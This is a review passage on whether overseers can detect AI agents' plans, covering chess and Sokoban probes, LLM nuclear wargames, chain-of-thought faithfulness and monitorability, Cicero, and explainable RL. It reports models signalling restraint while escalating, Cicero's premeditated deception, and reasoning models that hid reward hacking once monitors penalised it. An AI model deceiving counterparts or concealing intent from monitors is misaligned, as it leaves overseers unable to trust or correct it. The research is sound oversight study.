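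Traces of looking ahead remained in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could read the third move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles, and interfering with the same component still made the winning move less likely. But the late layers increasingly favoured cautious play, such as protecting the king. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

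They conclude that learned caution overrides the solution. The intervention supports this, but it was not very specific. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 additional puzzles and fail 129 that it had been getting right. The network also solved about a third of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before. Some of the gain may therefore come from making the network bolder on puzzles that tend to reward boldness.

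An overseer who found the winning line in Leela's activations and took it for the plan would have predicted the wrong move. Studying the network alone can also mislead an overseer about how the whole agent will play, because Leela's full program recovers the forgotten solutions if it has enough time to search. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023), a doctoral thesis at Cornell University, reports a related problem with AlphaZero, whose search can hide failures in the underlying network.

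### Drawing a Sokoban agent's plan on the board

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle about pushing boxes around walls and onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in way to predict the effects of its actions. They proposed to call it a planner only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result.

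The researchers fitted probes for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, either of which can be "never". Both facts concern the future, so the researchers could label them only after the agent finished. The simplest probes each used only one layer's 32 activations for a single square, but they did far better than a probe that used the board itself.

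When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, though sometimes with a gap. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as the agent computed. In one example, the agent first planned an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues report that changing the network's activations could steer the agent into forming and carrying out a different plan.

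Looking inside a similar network also helped to explain why an agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a puzzle. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the circling gives the network extra time to compute, and that training had encouraged it. Someone watching the screen might instead put it down to indecision or a fault. The plan inside the network predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead, and it becomes longer and better over the first few steps.

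A follow-up study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), partly worked out how such a network builds its plan. It found that certain groups of activations store the direction in which the agent will push a box from each square. The connections between these groups extend the path from square to square, and negative values mark the obstacles. This is much closer to a step-by-step account than anything researchers have for Leela.

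Sokoban suits these methods unusually well. The board is small and fully visible, the agent has no opponent, and researchers could guess beforehand that a plan would look like a set of arrows. A plan for a contest has to include responses to an opponent, which one arrow per square can't represent. Researchers would also find it much harder to guess what a probe should look for in a network that plans a military campaign.

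### Agents that act together or against each other

Researchers have done far less of this work on groups of agents. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe interpretability in that field as "anecdotal". They recommend applying methods developed for single networks, including probing and copying activations, to groups that have already been trained. These methods might show which agents play similar roles or help decode messages that agents have invented. Most of the paper proposes research rather than reporting results, and they call some of their directions speculative.

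The chess experiments depended on puzzles with one best line, so researchers knew which future moves to look for. Plans would be harder to study in poker or Stratego, where good players use mixed strategies. A researcher would have to recover a set of probabilities, including those for cards or pieces the agent did not have.

Interventions are also harder to interpret. If a researcher changes one agent's activations, the other agents respond to its new behaviour, so the outcome mixes the effect of the change with the effects of their responses. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and the interaction in any pair might affect the outcome. A joint plan may also be spread across the networks, with each agent representing only its own part.

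Agents can also coordinate without sending messages, and a researcher who monitored only a message channel would miss this coordination. In a simulated chase, Grupen measured how much the pursuers' movements influenced one another and found that the pursuers exchanged up to 0.375 bits of information per step through their positions alone.

Grupen also built agents that are easier to inspect. Each agent first estimates a list of concepts chosen by its designer, such as a teammate's position or orientation, and then uses those estimates to choose its action. A researcher can overwrite an estimate and see how far performance falls. The agents were probably coordinating if the team does much worse when they have false information about their teammates, and probably acting independently if performance barely changes. This method also exposed lazy agents, which left the work to others.

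In a game of capture the flag, one team suddenly began to dominate, and these tests showed how its two agents had divided the work. One depended only on its estimates of the opposing attacker and its team's flag, so Grupen identified it as the defender. The other, the attacker, depended on its estimates of both opponents and both flags.

This shows which agents depend on which information, but it does not show the team's plan the way the arrows do in Sokoban. The designer also has to choose the concepts in advance, so they will not include any new ones the agents discover. Poupart and colleagues doubt that agents designed to be readable will cope with complex tasks or large groups. If they are right, overseers of the strongest groups of agents will have to rely on methods that researchers have so far tested mainly on single networks.

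## Language models in simulated military crises

Researchers who test language models in simulated crises often can't inspect the networks, because many of the models are commercial products. Instead, they run the same crisis many times, change the instructions, or compare a model's choices with people's. Language models have often escalated in these games, sometimes abruptly. An abrupt escalation could be part of a plan that observers failed to follow, but it could also result from chance, a phrase in the instructions, or the game's scoring.

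### Eight countries over 14 days

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave each of eight language model agents a country with its own history and goals to run for 14 simulated days. Every day the agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack, and a language model then described the results, which became the starting point for the next day. One model played all eight countries in each simulation. The researchers tested five models that are now several generations old, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

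*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises the results: all five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in the decisions to escalate. The most escalatory model was a version of GPT-4 that had not gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards outputs that people score highly.

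The lack of a pattern is weak evidence of hidden strategy, because these models choose their words partly at random. A language model gives every possible next word a probability and then draws one. A setting called temperature, *T*, changes each probability *p* before the draw:

*p*ᵢ′ = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. If two words have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 99 and 1. Rivera and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for every model except Llama 2. The randomness in a model's word choice differs from a poker player's mixed strategy because nobody chose the probabilities to make its moves hard for an opponent to predict.

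Elbaum and Panter measured the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, by running the neutral scenario ten times at each of three temperatures with Mistral-7B, a small, freely available model. They scored each action on a scale from −2, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation. At a temperature of 1, the average score per country was 6.37, and scores ranged from about 1 to 12. At 0.01, the average was 3.33, and scores ranged from about 1 to 5. Much of the variation in this game was therefore random, and so was some of the escalation. A plausible reason is that a single nuclear attack cancels out thirty peace initiatives on this scale, so a few random choices of nuclear attack can raise the average a lot.

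The instructions mattered just as much. Elbaum and Panter added fewer than 50 words to the original prompt of about 1,800, telling the model to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, and the average score fell to 2.76. Nuclear actions disappeared altogether, but this is limited evidence of an effect. Without the extra words there were only about 0.08 nuclear actions per country in each run, or roughly six over all ten runs, and one or two bad runs could account for them. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the average score by only 8 per cent.

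Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Tests of one small model in one scenario are limited evidence for that conclusion, especially as their scoring doesn't measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals. Their results should also worry commanders, since a model's advice may depend heavily on 50 words that the commander has never seen.

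However, randomness cannot explain all the differences between models. Elbaum and Panter describe another study, by Jensen and colleagues, in which seven models answered questions about 400 geopolitical scenarios. The models differed widely in how readily they escalated, even though the temperature was zero throughout.

### Models and people in the same crisis

A model that seems erratic on its own may look ordinary when compared with a group of people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 107 people from academic, intelligence, military and government backgrounds, who worked in 21 teams. In their scenario, a US aircraft carrier and its escorts face a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Each team first recommends rules for using a new AI weapon. The President then uses the weapon regardless of the team's recommendation.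 It misfires and causes Chinese casualties, and the team has to plan what to do next.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the same briefing. In each game, one model wrote a discussion among six imagined advisers and then chose the team's actions. For 13 of the 21 possible actions, the rate at which GPT-3.5 chose the action did not differ significantly from the human teams' rate. For GPT-4, this was true of 8 actions. But with only 21 human teams, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

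The models' response to orders was harder to anticipate. The President's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, to limit damage to the ships and to avoid escalating the crisis. Adding these priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it became less likely to choose the options for holding fire. Both changes make some sense if a model gives protecting lives much more weight than avoiding escalation, but whoever wrote the orders might not have expected them.

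Lamparth and colleagues described every adviser on a team as a strict pacifist in some games and as an aggressive sociopath in others, but found no significant difference in what the models chose. The models did choose more aggressive actions when they wrote out a discussion between the imagined advisers than when they gave the team's decision directly, which brought their choices closer to those of the human teams. The advisers in these discussions hardly ever disagreed, even when the instructions asked them to.

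The models were not erratic from one move to the next. After an aggressive first move, the human teams chose an aggressive second move about 90 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 98 per cent and GPT-4 99 per cent. After a de-escalatory first move, the human teams chose an aggressive second move 67 per cent of the time, GPT-3.5 85 per cent and GPT-4 73 per cent. But the researchers classed 12 of the 14 options in the second move as aggressive, including defending and gathering intelligence at home, so high percentages were likely for any player.

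*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, with groups of US graduate students. The simulations covered the Arctic, the Middle East, a crisis over Taiwan and an American wildfire. In each round a player chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second.

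Random choices from menus of that size would match the students' choices between 17 and 33 per cent of the time, so by the second round the students' choices probably didn't help predict the models'. Agreement fell partly because the wildfire simulation, which produced the most agreement, had only one round. Another group of students might also have disagreed with the original group, and without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the disagreement is specific to the models. All six models chose more severe actions in the second round, as the students tended to.

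Some differences between models are large enough for testers to find before anyone relies on the models. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. LLaMA ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini ordered 0.90. These averages would help an army choose between models or reject them all, although Drinkall calls the models' targeting unpredictable, which may be fair for a single strike.

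### Payne's nuclear crises

The games so far mostly produce averages, but Payne's nuclear crisis game provides much more detail about single decisions. In it, a model reflects, forecasts its opponent's action, and then chooses a public signal and a private action. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

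Payne gave each of the 30 available actions a value hidden from the models. Complete surrender is worth −95, all-out conventional war 100, a tactical nuclear strike 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres 1,000. The side that chooses the higher-valued action in a turn generally gains territory, and a lead of 5 points wins the game outright. Each model played 12 games against its rivals. Claude won 8, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4.

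Payne counted a signal as honest if the action came within 50 points of it. GPT-5.2's signals were honest 75 per cent of the time, Claude's 72 per cent and Gemini's 50 per cent. Claude's low-level actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its actions between 200 and 500 were more aggressive than it had signalled. It repeatedly escalated to 850, a threat to destroy cities, but never went higher.

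An analyst who had read the logs of a few games could have predicted both habits. Claude's opponents could see its signals and actions from the previous five turns and a longer record of its worst deceptions, but according to Payne they still failed to adapt. Claude's strategy was opaque to the other models, but there is no sign that a person would have found it hard to follow.

The forecasts are harder to judge. Claude's missed the opponent's action by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149, but Payne's scale is uneven. An error of 85 points nearly spans the distance between a formal protest (3) and deep conventional strikes on the enemy's territory (90), but is less than the distance between a nuclear threat (350) and a nuclear strike (450). The models also forecast different opponents, and many of GPT-5.2's forecasts came from long, quiet games, including one of 40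 turns against itself. Measuring the models' skill would require comparing them with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last action.

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression. Their actions averaged 43 points higher than it forecast, whereas the actions of Gemini's opponents averaged 55 points lower than Gemini forecast. Claude's overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, leaving a net average error of only 6 points.

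### What the 95 per cent refers to

Commentators often repeat Payne's figure of 95 per cent as the share of games with nuclear use. Payne reports that 95 per cent of games (20 of 21) included an action with a value of 450 or more, which he calls tactical nuclear use. He gives the same figure for games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, give 95 per cent as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, but Payne reports that at least one side did so in every game.

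Each model took part in 14 games. Payne's percentages for each model correspond to these numbers of games:

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | "Tactical use" (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

The 95 per cent figure counts every game in which either side reached 450 at least once, so it is higher than the rate for any single model. The one game it leaves out must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went above 125.

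Even an option at 450 or more does not always involve using a nuclear weapon. The options at 850 and 950 are threats, and Payne mentions three times when a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. His counts also include accidental escalations. The number of games in which a model deliberately used nuclear weapons may therefore be somewhat below 20.

Most turns stayed well below this level. Payne counts 28 choices of 450 or more on turns before the last of a game. Even if both sides had made such a choice on the final turn of every game, the total would be 70 of about 650 choices. A typical game was a long contest of conventional force or threats that turned nuclear briefly, often near the end. That is still alarming compared with real crises between nuclear powers, none of which has led to nuclear use.

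No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may make concessions hard for the models to choose, or that they may think any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under his rules, a side that concedes while its opponent presses on loses territory, and territory decides the game.

### GPT-5.2's turn to nuclear weapons

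GPT-5.2 was the most surprising model. In games without a deadline, its highest action was typically 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward), and it lost all four games against rivals. In games with a deadline, its highest action was typically 900, and it won six of eight.

In one 12-turn game, Claude led GPT-5.2 by nearly 4 points on turn 11 and wrote that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". Claude predicted a nuclear test or demonstration at worst, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won outright.

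In another game, which had a 20-turn deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear threat on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional assault. On turn 19, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it announced, and forecast all-out conventional war. The game recorded GPT-5.2's next action as strategic nuclear war.

Payne contradicts himself about whether GPT-5.2 chose this last step. Under his accident rule, any action worth 125 or more has a 5 to 15 per cent chance of moving one to three steps up the scale, and only the side that acted learns that it was an accident. In the main text, he writes that GPT-5.2 chose 725, a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, and that an accident raised it to 1,000. He writes that an accident also raised a choice of 950 to 1,000 in another game. But in several footnotes, he writes that GPT-5.2 chose 1,000.

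The main text is more convincing. An action worth 725 is three steps below 1,000, so the accident is possible under the rule. GPT-5.2 also wrote that its strikes were "strictly limited to military targets", which fits the option at 725 but not an attack on population centres. Payne has put his results online, so anyone can check. Which version is right matters because he takes the two cases as a sign that training left GPT-5.2 unwilling to start an all-out nuclear war even when it was losing, though two cases would be weak evidence for that either way.

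The accident also made the move look more deceptive than it was. GPT-5.2 signaled 725 on turn 19 and, according to the main text, also chose 725. Gemini could not see the signal until both sides had acted. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents tended to read accidents as deliberate aggression.

Payne describes GPT-5.2 as having "weaponized" its reputation for restraint, though he leaves open whether this was intentional. The reasons he quotes from GPT-5.2 for turn 19 include the approaching deadline, its territorial deficit and an expected nuclear move by Gemini, but not any advantage from having seemed harmless. Those may not be the real reasons, but the record fits a simpler explanation, that GPT-5.2 held back while it had time to recover and escalated when it did not. A person who knew the rules might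 well have expected a losing player to gamble just before the end.

The deadline itself may not have made the difference, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, Payne tells the models that success requires "decisive nuclear action". But his contest over mineral deposits has no such language, and GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons both times it played that scenario against a rival. This suggests that the cause was the deadline, or the rule that whoever held more territory at the end would win everything. Payne also mentions early rounds of a first-strike scenario in which he did not enforce the deadline and GPT-5.2 still de-escalated. That would support the deadline explanation, but he doesn't list this scenario among those used for the games without deadlines.

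### The dispute over what such games show

Panda and Reddie accept that Payne's game can teach people about language models, but deny that it can teach much about war between states led by people. They regard a wargame as a way to study human judgement. Since it is hard to explain why a model acts as it does, they think games between models give analysts only "an opaque version of existing algorithmic models".

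Twenty-one games between language models cannot show how a president would behave. But if governments start taking advice from language models, how the models behave in a crisis will matter, whether or not they behave like people.

Panda and Reddie also think the escalation is unsurprising. Language models learn from human writing, and writing on nuclear strategy deals far more with threats and resolve than with ending a crisis. This could explain why the models make threats under pressure, but it cannot by itself explain why GPT-5.2 was restrained in one group of games and aggressive in another, since its training was the same in both.

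Panda and Reddie seem to have misread Payne on the effect of training on human feedback. They say he hypothesizes that it produces "escalation-happy patterns", but Payne actually suggests that it made GPT-5.2 more restrained, until a deadline overcame the restraint. In the study by Rivera and colleagues, the model without such training escalated the most, which fits Payne's view better, although there was only one such model.

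Another group of writers, replying to Panda and Reddie in War on the Rocks, offered a different explanation. They set up a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, and had AI players set their own aims and describe their actions in their own words instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, though there were some nuclear demonstrations. The writers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the writers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

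The writers suggest that escalation may depend on the objectives a game sets rather than on the models' dispositions. They caution that they had only a few runs of each version and cannot rule out other explanations. Unlike Payne's game, theirs let the models choose their actions freely and set no goals, so they don't know which of these two differences kept the earlier runs peaceful.

Payne's three models behaved quite differently under the same rules, so the game's objectives cannot fully explain their behavior. But instructions to win something do seem to matter a great deal. Lamparth and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 fired more often when it was given the President's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalation. A model that fights after being ordered to settle a dispute on its own terms may simply be following the order. That is still dangerous, but a commander would have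 little trouble understanding it.

### Telling the sources of surprise apart

A surprising move in these games could come from random sampling, the wording of the instructions, the design of the game, or a plan that rivals did not recognize. Researchers can tell these causes apart only by changing one while holding the others fixed.

Researchers have best isolated the effects of sampling and wording, because both are easy to vary. Elbaum and Panter varied the temperature and the prompt separately, holding the other fixed each time. Both changes had large effects on Mistral-7B, but it is much weaker than the models Payne used, so the effects may differ in size for those models. It is unclear from Payne's tournament how much of the models' behavior was random, because each pair generally played a scenario only once. If someone reran GPT-5.2's turn 19 a hundred times, it might choose a nuclear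 campaign in nearly all of the runs or in only a few.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests the effect of wording more strictly than earlier work. Nine models play a country with nuclear weapons against one without them. The researchers keep everything before the tenth round the same and change only the language of the prompt, so any difference in that round, apart from random variation, must come from the language. Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine would make that decision when it was a move in an academic game. A tester who had asked only the direct question would have been badly misled about what these models will do.

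Evidence about game design is much weaker, because the runs with Red and Blue are too few to support a firm conclusion and Payne changed the deadline together with the story. An experimenter could fix this by changing only the deadline in one of his scenarios, or by keeping the deadline and changing how much territory a nuclear strike gains.

The same experiment would help to show whether GPT-5.2 was planning. If the model holds back until just before the deadline, whenever that falls, it may only be reacting to the deadline. If it also holds back less against an opponent that cannot remember earlier turns, and so cannot come to see it as harmless, that would be much stronger evidence that its restraint was preparation for the strike. Payne's data cannot distinguish these possibilities.

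Researchers would need to repeat any such experiment as models change. Payne expected newer versions to replace his three models soon, and stronger ones are already available. Later studies also cover a wider range of situations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for example, includes proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. A stronger model might plan further ahead, but it might also follow its instructions more consistently, which would make it easier to predict.

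All of Payne's evidence that rivals failed to foresee a move comes from other language models. A person might not have made Gemini's mistake on turn 19. Researchers could give crisis experts the rules, the deadline and the log up to turn 18, then ask them to estimate the probability of each of the 30 options. This would show whether people would also have failed to foresee GPT-5.2's strike.

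## Whether an agent's stated reasons reveal its plan

Payne's models wrote out their reasons in ordinary words before every move, but a language model can write a good explanation for a move whether or not the explanation describes what led to it. Observers may therefore still need to search its activations for a plan.

### Faithful and plausible reasons

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the action, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Suppose a briefing mentions that the general prefers the northern road. A planning model recommends that road and writes that its bridges are stronger. This is true, so the staff find the explanation plausible. But if the model would have recommended the southern road had the general preferred that one, the explanation is unfaithful, because it omits the general's preference.

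Staff officers can judge whether a model's explanation is plausible by reading it, but to judge whether it is faithful to the model's actual reasons, they need to know what the model would have done with a different briefing. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing the input.

### Tests with planted hints

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 freely available reasoning models, which write a long text called a chain of thought before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. Another language model then judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. The result is a simple fraction:

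faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning credits the hint / all influenced answers

The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the reasoning credited the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, with little relation to their size. The kind of hint made a large difference too:

| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Credited (main judge) | Credited (keyword method) |
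|---|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data file lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword method accepted any chain of thought that contained a telltale phrase, such as one about the professor's belief, and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The two columns differ most for the professor because models almost always mentioned the professor, but the main judge classified only about half of their reasoning as relying on the professor's opinion. Young did not have people label a sample by hand, so it is unclear which column is more accurate.

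Young's test follows one that Chen and colleagues published in 2025. By Young's account, they found faithfulness rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, but used more explicit hints and broader judging criteria, and the provider may have updated the model in the meantime. A faithfulness rate therefore describes a model in one particular test and cannot be assumed to stay the same in a wargame.

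Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. In a sixth condition, Young added no text and only reordered the options so that the wrong answer came first. The models switched to that answer 186 times in 5,976 attempts. If they would have switched about as many times without being told about an earlier conversation, they had no influence to report in more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the table's first row.

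*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It can omit one influence and still describe the other steps accurately. This matters for wargames, where a decision has many causes and no readable explanation could list them all. But the missing cause may be the one a commander most needs to know. For example, a general who knew that the staff's AI chose a route because the general liked it would want a second opinion.

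Young also counted keywords separately in the chains of thought and the final answers. About 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress mention of the hint. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short, and people who ask an exam question want the solution rather than an account of how it was reached. Under either explanation, a commander who receives only the final recommendation misses much of what an analyst can read in the chain of thought.

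### Useful without being complete

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by 41 researchers from AI companies, government and elsewhere, argues that a chain of thought can be valuable even if it is incomplete. An overseer can catch a model planning sabotage without a list of everything that influenced it, as long as the text shows the intention often enough for a person or a monitoring program to notice. Researchers call this property monitorability. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for faithfulness is not evidence for monitorability, or vice versa. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two parts of monitorability: legibility, whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains the reasoning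 needed to reach the answer.

Korbak and colleagues give a technical reason to expect a model's written reasoning to show some of how it reached its plan. A transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers, and results from the last layers can get back to the first only through the words the model writes. A long calculation in which each step depends on the one before therefore has to go through the text, much as most people need paper for long division. On easier tasks, models often write out reasoning they could manage without.

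Models can do increasingly long tasks without writing out their reasoning. In *Think Fast*, Gould and Ward (2026) tested models this way on more than 30,000 questions, including some about strategy. They estimate that GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a little over three minutes, and that the task length at which models reach this success rate has doubled roughly every year. Their median projection for 2030 is 25 minutes, with a lot of uncertainty. A staff needs far longer than that to plan a campaign, so a model would probably have to write down much of its plan. But a person might need only a few minutes to choose one move from a menu of 30, so a model may make that choice without relying on the reflection it writes beforehand.

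Training can also make the text less informative. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and not for its chain of thought. This puts less pressure on the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, though the text may drift away from ordinary English. Rewarding the reasoning directly is riskier. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes models that exploited loopholes in coding tasks and often said so in their chains of thought. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent. An army that trained a planning model to write reassuring reasons might get the same result.

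In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the chain-of-thought monitorability of its new model GPT-6 Astra compared with earlier models, according to the safety document quoted by Gizmodo. The model's successor did even worse on some tests, as OpenAI acknowledges in its summary in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about this one model than about the precedent set by its reported design, a "looped" transformer, which reuses its layers and so can do more work between written words. They expected other companies to copy the design and take it further. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, wanted OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a smaller model that writes at length is easier to monitor and can sometimes match a larger one that writes little,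 but it needs more computing power to do so.

Korbak and colleagues warn that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that a model had no other plan if the model could have worked one out in its activations.

### Cicero's messages and moves

Cicero, an agent Meta presented in 2022, connects words to plans differently. It plays Diplomacy, in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. Players negotiate in private, write their orders secretly and reveal them all at once, and the rules don't require them to keep promises. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero finished in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game.

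A reasoning model writes first and acts afterwards. Cicero works out its moves first and writes messages to fit them:

1. A network trained on human games predicts what every player will probably do, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planner adjusts those predictions towards moves with better expected results, with a penalty for moves that a person would be unlikely to make.
3. Cicero takes from this the move it intends to play, and a move it would like the other player to make and that the other player might accept.
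4. A language model receives both moves, along with the board and the conversation, and writes a message.
5. Filters throw out messages that are nonsense, contradict the intended moves or would hurt Cicero's position.
6. When a reply arrives, the process starts again, and the orders come from the latest plan.

The language model takes the planner's intended moves as input, so its messages depend on the plan by design. Meta's raters found about 93 per cent of a sample of messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83 per cent when the model was given the board but not the intended moves.

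Cicero's moves could still contradict its earlier messages because it kept replanning. It might promise Italy support while planning to give it, then receive a message from Austria, compute a better move and attack Italy. Italy couldn't tell from the attack whether the promise had been sincere, but someone with the log of intended moves could check whether it matched Cicero's plan when it was made.

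Peter Park and colleagues, in a 2023 survey of AI deception, argue that some of Cicero's deception was premeditated. In one game it played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would help if anyone invaded there. Park and colleagues say it then told Germany that England had been fooled, which makes a change of plan a less natural explanation. Meta had tried to make Cicero largely honest by tying its messages to moves it intended. That does little to stop an agent from leaving things out, or from promising help in a situation its current orders don't cover.

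The messages are also much less reliable about reasons than about moves. Cicero's planner works with moves, probabilities and expected results. When Cicero wrote in a message that it distrusted a neighbour, the language model had produced what a human player might say at that point, and the planner had computed nothing about trust. Park and colleagues give an extreme example in which Cicero went down for ten minutes and, when a player asked where it had been, replied that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

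### Whether explanations help people predict an agent

Even a faithful explanation is of limited use if the reader still can't predict what the agent will do next. Most tests of whether explanations help people make such predictions have used real-time strategy games. In these tests, software computes the explanations from the agent or from a model of it, and the agent doesn't write them itself.

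In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) showed 120 people clips of an agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II with four possible actions. Some participants could ask why the agent did something, or why it didn't do something else. The answers came from the researchers' diagram of causes and effects in the game, which showed, for instance, that supply depots allow more soldiers and that soldiers destroy more enemy buildings. All participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct prediction and 1 for "I don't know".

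People who had the causal explanations scored 10.90 out of 16 on average, and people who had no explanations scored 8.53. This is a modest improvement, equal to about one more correct prediction in eight. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The explanations did not significantly change people's trust in the agent or how well they felt they understood it.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) got a less encouraging result in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They built a small game in which the agent had to attack one of four quadrants of a map, and 124 people predicted 14 of its choices. After each prediction, some participants saw bars showing the rewards the agent expected from each option, some saw a map of the features that most influenced its choice, and the rest saw both or neither. At the end, people who had seen both described the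 agent's method significantly better than those who had seen neither. Eight participants noticed that the agent gave too much weight to the risk of hitting its own side, and all eight had seen the reward bars.

Seeing explanations did not consistently help people predict the agent's choices. On three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both kinds of explanation did worst and people who saw neither did best. This was apparently because the first group tried to take everything into account, while the second used a simple rule, such as attacking the weakest enemy. Observers most need explanations for counter-intuitive moves, such as attacking an enemy that is neither the strongest nor the weakest, but every group did no better than guessing on these.

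*How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (2024) compares Anderson and colleagues' data with data from a game that has 144 possible actions. A random guess is right a quarter of the time in Anderson's game and less than 1 per cent of the time in the larger one. Counting only exact predictions in a large game may therefore miss real understanding, such as that of an analyst who expects an attack one square to the left of where it comes. A real campaign offers far more choices than either game.

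Many studies ask people how well they understand an agent without testing whether they do. *CausalXRL* (2026) measures trust partly by asking participants whether they feel able to anticipate the agents' next moves. *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) asked Diplomacy players to rate their understanding of how a strategy would affect friends and enemies, before and after an explanation. The ratings rose with most kinds of explanation, but they can't show whether anyone would have predicted a betrayal.

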